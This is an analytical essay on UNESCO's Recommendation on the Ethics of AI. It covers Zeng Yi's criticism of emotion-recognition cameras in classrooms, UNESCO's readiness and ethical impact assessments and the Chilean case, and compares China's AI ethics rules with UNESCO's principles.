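Zeng Yi had criticised the use of cameras to analyse pupils' faces and emotions in class before governments wrote the ban. In his slides of November 2020, he discussed the practice under a heading about the long-term effects of the "abuse of AI", and noted that it had appeared in China, America and the EU.

His objections were mainly about education. He argued that children should learn to improve their behaviour by observing others and thinking about themselves, and that constant monitoring replaces this learning. He thought the cameras had changed relations between teachers and pupils "in a bad and unreliable way". He also imagined a pupil who, after 18 years of being monitored by AI, is asked to study it as a profession and either wants nothing to do with it or builds a technology to save people from it.

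Zeng then described a possible benefit of AI in schools. Bullying happens among pupils and between teachers and pupils, and a Japanese city was planning to use AI to track and prevent it. He did not explain in the slides how he would weigh this benefit against his concerns about emotion recognition, so they support a criticism of that technology but not a call to ban every camera in schools.

Elsewhere in the slides he reported a survey on privacy during the pandemic, with 1,137 participants from all of China's provinces and some Chinese speakers abroad. Participants still thought privacy mattered in the emergency, but they were more willing to allow access to their facial data when there were serious security concerns. Zeng thus had a real interest in privacy and expressed it publicly, but in these slides he did not criticize state surveillance of adults. His view of classrooms did not conflict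 with Beijing's position either, since China's education ministry had said in 2019 that it would curb and regulate facial recognition in schools.

It is unclear whether the Recommendation's sentence on mass surveillance rules out emotion recognition in schools. Cameras in every school in a country would probably count as mass surveillance, but cameras in one classroom probably would not, even though the child there is watched just as closely. Zeng's objections apply in both cases. The EU avoided this difficulty by explicitly prohibiting emotion recognition in schools, with exceptions for medical and safety reasons.

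Other parts of the Recommendation fit the case better. Paragraph 26 requires "rigorous scientific foundations", and psychologists dispute whether a face reliably shows what a person feels. A system that marks a pupil as bored when she is frowning in concentration would fail that requirement even if only one classroom used it. Under paragraph 15, people who interact with AI, including children, should never be "objectified", and paragraph 34 calls for an assessment of the effects on privacy. Children in China also have a binding protection that adults there lack, because China has ratified the Convention on the Rights of the Child, which forbids arbitrary or unlawful interference with a child's privacy.

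## Putting the Recommendation into practice at UNESCO and in China

UNESCO cannot make a government follow the Recommendation, so most of its work since 2021 has gone into helping governments that want to. Its main tools are two assessments that the Recommendation called on it to develop. The readiness assessment examines a country, including its laws, institutions, skills and infrastructure. The ethical impact assessment examines one AI system, such as software that a ministry might buy to sort benefit claims. Ministries can still buy harmful systems in a country that does well on the readiness assessment. They can carry out the ethical impact assessment even if their country has no AI policy.

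### Assessing a country

UNESCO launched both tools in Prague in December 2022. UNESCO's *Readiness Assessment Methodology* (2023) outlines a process that each country can adapt to its circumstances and budget:

1. UNESCO selects a country, sometimes at the government's request, and seeks support from senior politicians.
2. A national team forms. Ideally it includes officials from several ministries, UNESCO staff, the country's national commission for UNESCO, academics, civil society and business.
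3. UNESCO trains the team, which agrees on a plan of work.
4. A local consultant or research organisation coordinates the work and combines the answers. A workshop halfway through can deal with missing data.
5. The team presents a draft report to a wider group. UNESCO also introduces the ethical impact assessment at this point.
6. UNESCO publishes the final report online, with a roadmap of the institutions the country needs to build or strengthen. The country can ask for a new assessment later.

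The questions cover five dimensions: legal, social and cultural, scientific and educational, economic, and technical. Some need a descriptive answer. For example, the team has to say whether the government tells people when an AI system profiles them or makes decisions about them in public services. If the country has a national AI strategy, the team reports whether the strategy has a budget, a detailed plan and a body in charge, which helps separate working policies from those that exist only on paper. Other questions need a number, such as the share of people with electricity or the distance to the nearest data centre.

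UNESCO describes the consultant as independent, but government officials sit on the team that leads the assessment. These officials know where the data is and can act on the findings, but they also have an interest in a favorable report. UNESCO does not rank countries, which weakens that incentive but also removes a source of pressure to improve.

Chile was one of the first countries to complete the process. It took part in a project with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, alongside Brazil, Senegal and Morocco. UNESCO worked on the assessment for a year with the Chilean government and the firm Foresight Consultancy, partly to recommend updates to Chile's national AI policy. UNESCO (2025) reported to a UN commission on science and technology that the main weakness they found was poor coordination between ministries on data quality and sharing. It blamed this for a lack of policies on AI and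 the environment and a shortage of information about AI's effects on children, women and sexual minorities.

UNESCO lists several steps Chile took after the assessment, including a cybersecurity law that created a national agency. The bill reached Chile's Congress in March 2022, nine months before UNESCO launched its assessment method, so the assessment cannot have prompted it. Chile also drew up a technical standard for open data and relaunched its national data portal. These steps match the assessment's findings more closely, though a digital government office would have had its own reasons to take them.

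The best evidence of influence is Chile's national AI policy. Chile updated the policy in 2024 and also introduced an AI bill. The assessment was supposed to inform the update, and UNESCO presented both the update and the bill as "following UNESCO's recommendations". But the bill sorts AI systems by level of risk, as the EU's AI Act does, so UNESCO was not the only influence.

### Assessing a system

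UNESCO's *Ethical Impact Assessment* (2023) is mainly for officials who buy AI, because public purchasing is one of the main ways algorithms enter sensitive services. Developers can use it too. Officials should start the assessment before they choose a system. They can put some of the questions to bidders, write the answers into the contract, and return to the assessment periodically once the system is in use.

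In the first part, officials describe the system and its aim, explain why they prefer AI to a simpler method, name the person with final authority and plan how to consult the people affected. They also have to say whether they intend the system for social scoring or mass surveillance, whether somebody else could adapt it for either, and what safeguards would prevent this.

UNESCO describes these as uses that the Recommendation "prohibits" and wants officials to rule them out before going further. This supports reading the Recommendation's sentence as a general rule against both uses, rather than as examples to weigh case by case. However, the guidance does not bind states. Neither the Recommendation nor the screening questions define the two terms, so officials decide for themselves what counts.

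In the second part, for each principle, officials describe the safeguards in place and estimate the system's good and bad effects. Under safety and security, for example, they explain how they protect the training data from tampering and how they would detect it. They assess how severe and how likely each possible harm is, who would suffer it and for how long, and how far it could be put right. They then say what would reduce the harm and which extreme cases would justify switching the system off immediately.

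Officials can use the resulting record of risks and remedies to change the design or the contract. UNESCO encourages governments to publish the record but does not require it, so a ministry can assess its own purchase and keep the findings private.

### The spread of the assessments and the reports by states

In November 2025 UNESCO said that more than 70 countries were carrying out the readiness assessment, and counted 28 assessments in Africa. Not all of these countries had finished. UNDP's *BANGLADESH Artificial Intelligence Readiness Assessment Report* (2025), for instance, appeared only that month.

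Much of the money comes from donors. Japan has paid for assessments in 24 countries, with a focus on Africa and small island states, and the McGovern Foundation has supported 15. The European Commission is backing trials of both tools in 18 countries. The total therefore reflects demand and funding in developing countries more than scrutiny of the leading AI powers.

Many of the findings concern gaps in access to technology, which a government can admit more easily than abuses of its own power. UNESCO reported that 17% of people in rural Kenya had an internet connection, against 44% in urban areas. In Senegal, farming tools trained only on data from urban, French-speaking regions worked poorly in the countryside. These are ethical problems under the Recommendation because its principle of fairness requires the benefits of AI to reach everyone.

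States are also due to report to UNESCO every four years, separately from the assessments. For the first round, UNESCO asked each government to name a contact person by 30 September 2024. That person would then get access to an online questionnaire in which the government describes its own conduct. UNESCO publishes a state's results only with its permission. It is unclear whether China replied or what the results of the round were.

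### Zeng Yi's work on implementation

According to the BrainCog website, Zeng joined UNESCO's High-Level Expert Group on the Implementation of the Recommendation in 2022. The group has more than 20 members, who serve in their individual capacity. Its clearest product is the readiness assessment. UNESCO's staff drafted it, the experts discussed the draft in five sub-groups, one for each dimension of the assessment, and the staff revised it in response.

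There is no public account of which sub-group Zeng joined or what he proposed. He could have influenced how UNESCO examines countries, but no particular question can be credited to him. The case for his influence is weaker than for the 2020 drafts, because this time the experts commented on what the staff had drafted.

Zeng's employer, the Chinese Academy of Sciences, is linked to another UNESCO body, AI Ethics Experts Without Borders. This network advises governments on request, mainly using the two assessments. It started in February 2024 and had more than 100 experts from over 30 countries by late 2025. ITU's *United Nations Activities on Artificial Intelligence (AI) 2024* lists the Academy among the network's academic partners, along with Harvard, MIT and others. The network does not appear in Zeng's list of posts, so this is evidence only of the Academy's involvement.

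His own research centre announced a separate programme in February 2022. The International Research Center for AI Ethics and Governance described its contribution as voluntary and presented these projects:

- AI Governance Online, a service to help companies, governments and the public check their own conduct, would have the Recommendation at its core.
- Linking AI Principles, a comparison of AI ethics documents, had added the Recommendation to its table.
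- The AI for SDGs Think Tank would collect more examples of AI that serves the UN's Sustainable Development Goals.
- The Cultural Interactions Engine would use language processing and machine learning to find connections between the cultural sites on UNESCO's World Heritage List.
- The AI Carbon Efficiency Observatory would use published research to judge whether particular uses of AI justify their carbon emissions.

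AI Governance Online comes closest to putting the Recommendation into practice, because an organisation could use it to compare its conduct with the text. The carbon project also fits well, since the Recommendation asks states to account for AI's environmental impact. The centre was extending the think tank and the comparison of principles, which already existed. The heritage project applies AI to culture and does little to govern AI. The announcement gave no targets or deadlines, and it is unclear how many of the projects are still running.

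### China's AI ethics rules

China's work on AI ethics began before UNESCO's. MERICS's *Lofty principles, conflicting incentives* recounts that the State Council's 2017 AI development plan promised an initial system of laws, ethical norms and security assessments by 2025. In June 2019 the national committee on AI governance, which Zeng joined that year, issued eight principles. The first was harmony and the last was "agile governance", meaning rules that adapt as the technology changes.

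The same committee published a fuller set of ethical norms on 25 September 2021, two months before UNESCO adopted the Recommendation. It presented them as a way to carry out the 2017 plan and the 2019 principles. The June 2021 text was finished by then and Zeng knew the drafts, so some influence from UNESCO is possible. One of the norms, improving ethical literacy, resembles UNESCO's principle of awareness and literacy. But the Beijing AI Principles had already included education and training in 2019, so the idea may not have come from UNESCO.

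According to the legal publisher Chambers, China's 2023 ethics review rules classify certain AI activities as high-risk and require institutions to review them. The rules cite China's law on scientific and technological progress and a 2022 policy on research ethics as their basis. Like the ethical impact assessment, they make people consider a project's risks before it goes ahead, but Chinese institutions have to follow them. Zeng also works within this system, having chaired the Chinese Academy of Sciences' ethics committee for information technology and AI since 2021.

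China has since issued new AI ethics guidelines, with nine principles and six major risks. IAPP's *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region*, from an association of privacy professionals, summarises them. They compare with UNESCO's ten principles as follows:

| UNESCO's principle | Nearest match in the Chinese guidelines |
|---|---|
| Proportionality and do no harm | "risk rationality", in part |
| Safety and security | "privacy and security"; "controllability and credibility" |
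| Fairness and non-discrimination | "fairness and impartiality"; algorithmic discrimination as a risk |
| Sustainability | damage to ecosystems as a risk |
| Privacy and data protection | "privacy and security" |
| Human oversight and determination | weakening of human oversight as a risk |
| Transparency and explainability | "transparency" |
| Responsibility and accountability | a duty on developers, without its own heading |
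| Awareness and literacy | none among the headings |
| Multi-stakeholder and adaptive governance | "agile governance", which matches only "adaptive" |

The two lists have much in common. The Chinese list also includes disruption of public order as a risk, which has no counterpart among UNESCO's principles. None of its nine headings covers a role for groups outside government in governing AI, and harmony, the first of the 2019 principles, is not among them.

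The guidelines are consistent with much of the Recommendation, but this is poor evidence that UNESCO influenced them. Fairness, privacy and transparency appear in dozens of AI ethics documents, and China's own principles included the more distinctive "agile governance" two years before the Recommendation.

China also draws on other UN agreements in its international proposals. On 17 July 2026, it released an action plan on AI ethics governance in Shanghai. According to CADE's *China releases action plan on international AI ethics governance*, the plan's framework is the UN's Pact for the Future and the Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted in 2024. MLex's *China unveils global AI-ethics plan with tiered-risk framework* reports that the plan also proposes different levels of oversight for emerging technologies such as AI agents.

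China does not appear to have published a readiness assessment. UNESCO's November 2025 account does not mention one, but it names only some of the 70 or more countries involved, so China may have started one without announcing it.

### Do voluntary tools change anything?

Critics of the Recommendation argue that a state can adopt it, fill in a questionnaire and carry on as before. UNESCO replies that the text covers how to put its values into policy as well as what those values are. In the foreword to the readiness assessment, UNESCO's Gabriela Ramos argued that self-regulation was not enough and that countries needed capable governments. On this view, a ministry needs laws and staff before it can protect people from a biased algorithm, and the assessment shows what it lacks.

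This is a good answer for countries that lack capacity. Chile's policy update is some evidence for it, as is UNESCO's support for the African Union's AI strategy and its implementation, which draws on the 28 African assessments. But it doesn't work well for governments that could restrain themselves and choose not to. China has detailed AI rules and plenty of officials to enforce them, so a report on gaps in its institutions would do little about the surveillance in Xinjiang.

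Governments can also claim credit for rules that agree with the Recommendation, even if the Recommendation didn't lead them to change anything. UNESCO's Global Forum on the Ethics of AI, the main meeting on the Recommendation, took place in Riyadh from 15 to 17 September 2026. Xinhua's Arabic service reported 1,200 participants and more than 100 speakers. Abdullah Alghamdi, the head of Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority, told the forum that his country's 2022 AI ethics principles were in line with the Recommendation. He also pointed to its data protection law, which dates from September 2021 and predates the Recommendation.

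UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, was less satisfied. She said at the forum's opening that AI was advancing at unprecedented speed "while governance struggles to keep pace" (Xinhua, *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance*, 2026). *Interoperability in AI Safety Governance* (2026), a UN University report with studies of China, South Korea, Singapore and Britain, also lists fragmented regulation and a lack of global coordination among the remaining obstacles.

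Better records would help show which changes UNESCO has brought about. The UN inspector Goitsemang (2026) found in *Review of management and administration* that UNESCO as a whole has no central system for tracking decisions, and that this weakens accountability. For the Recommendation, the most useful record would link each item in a country's roadmap to the law or budget that carried it out, and show whether the government had already planned it.
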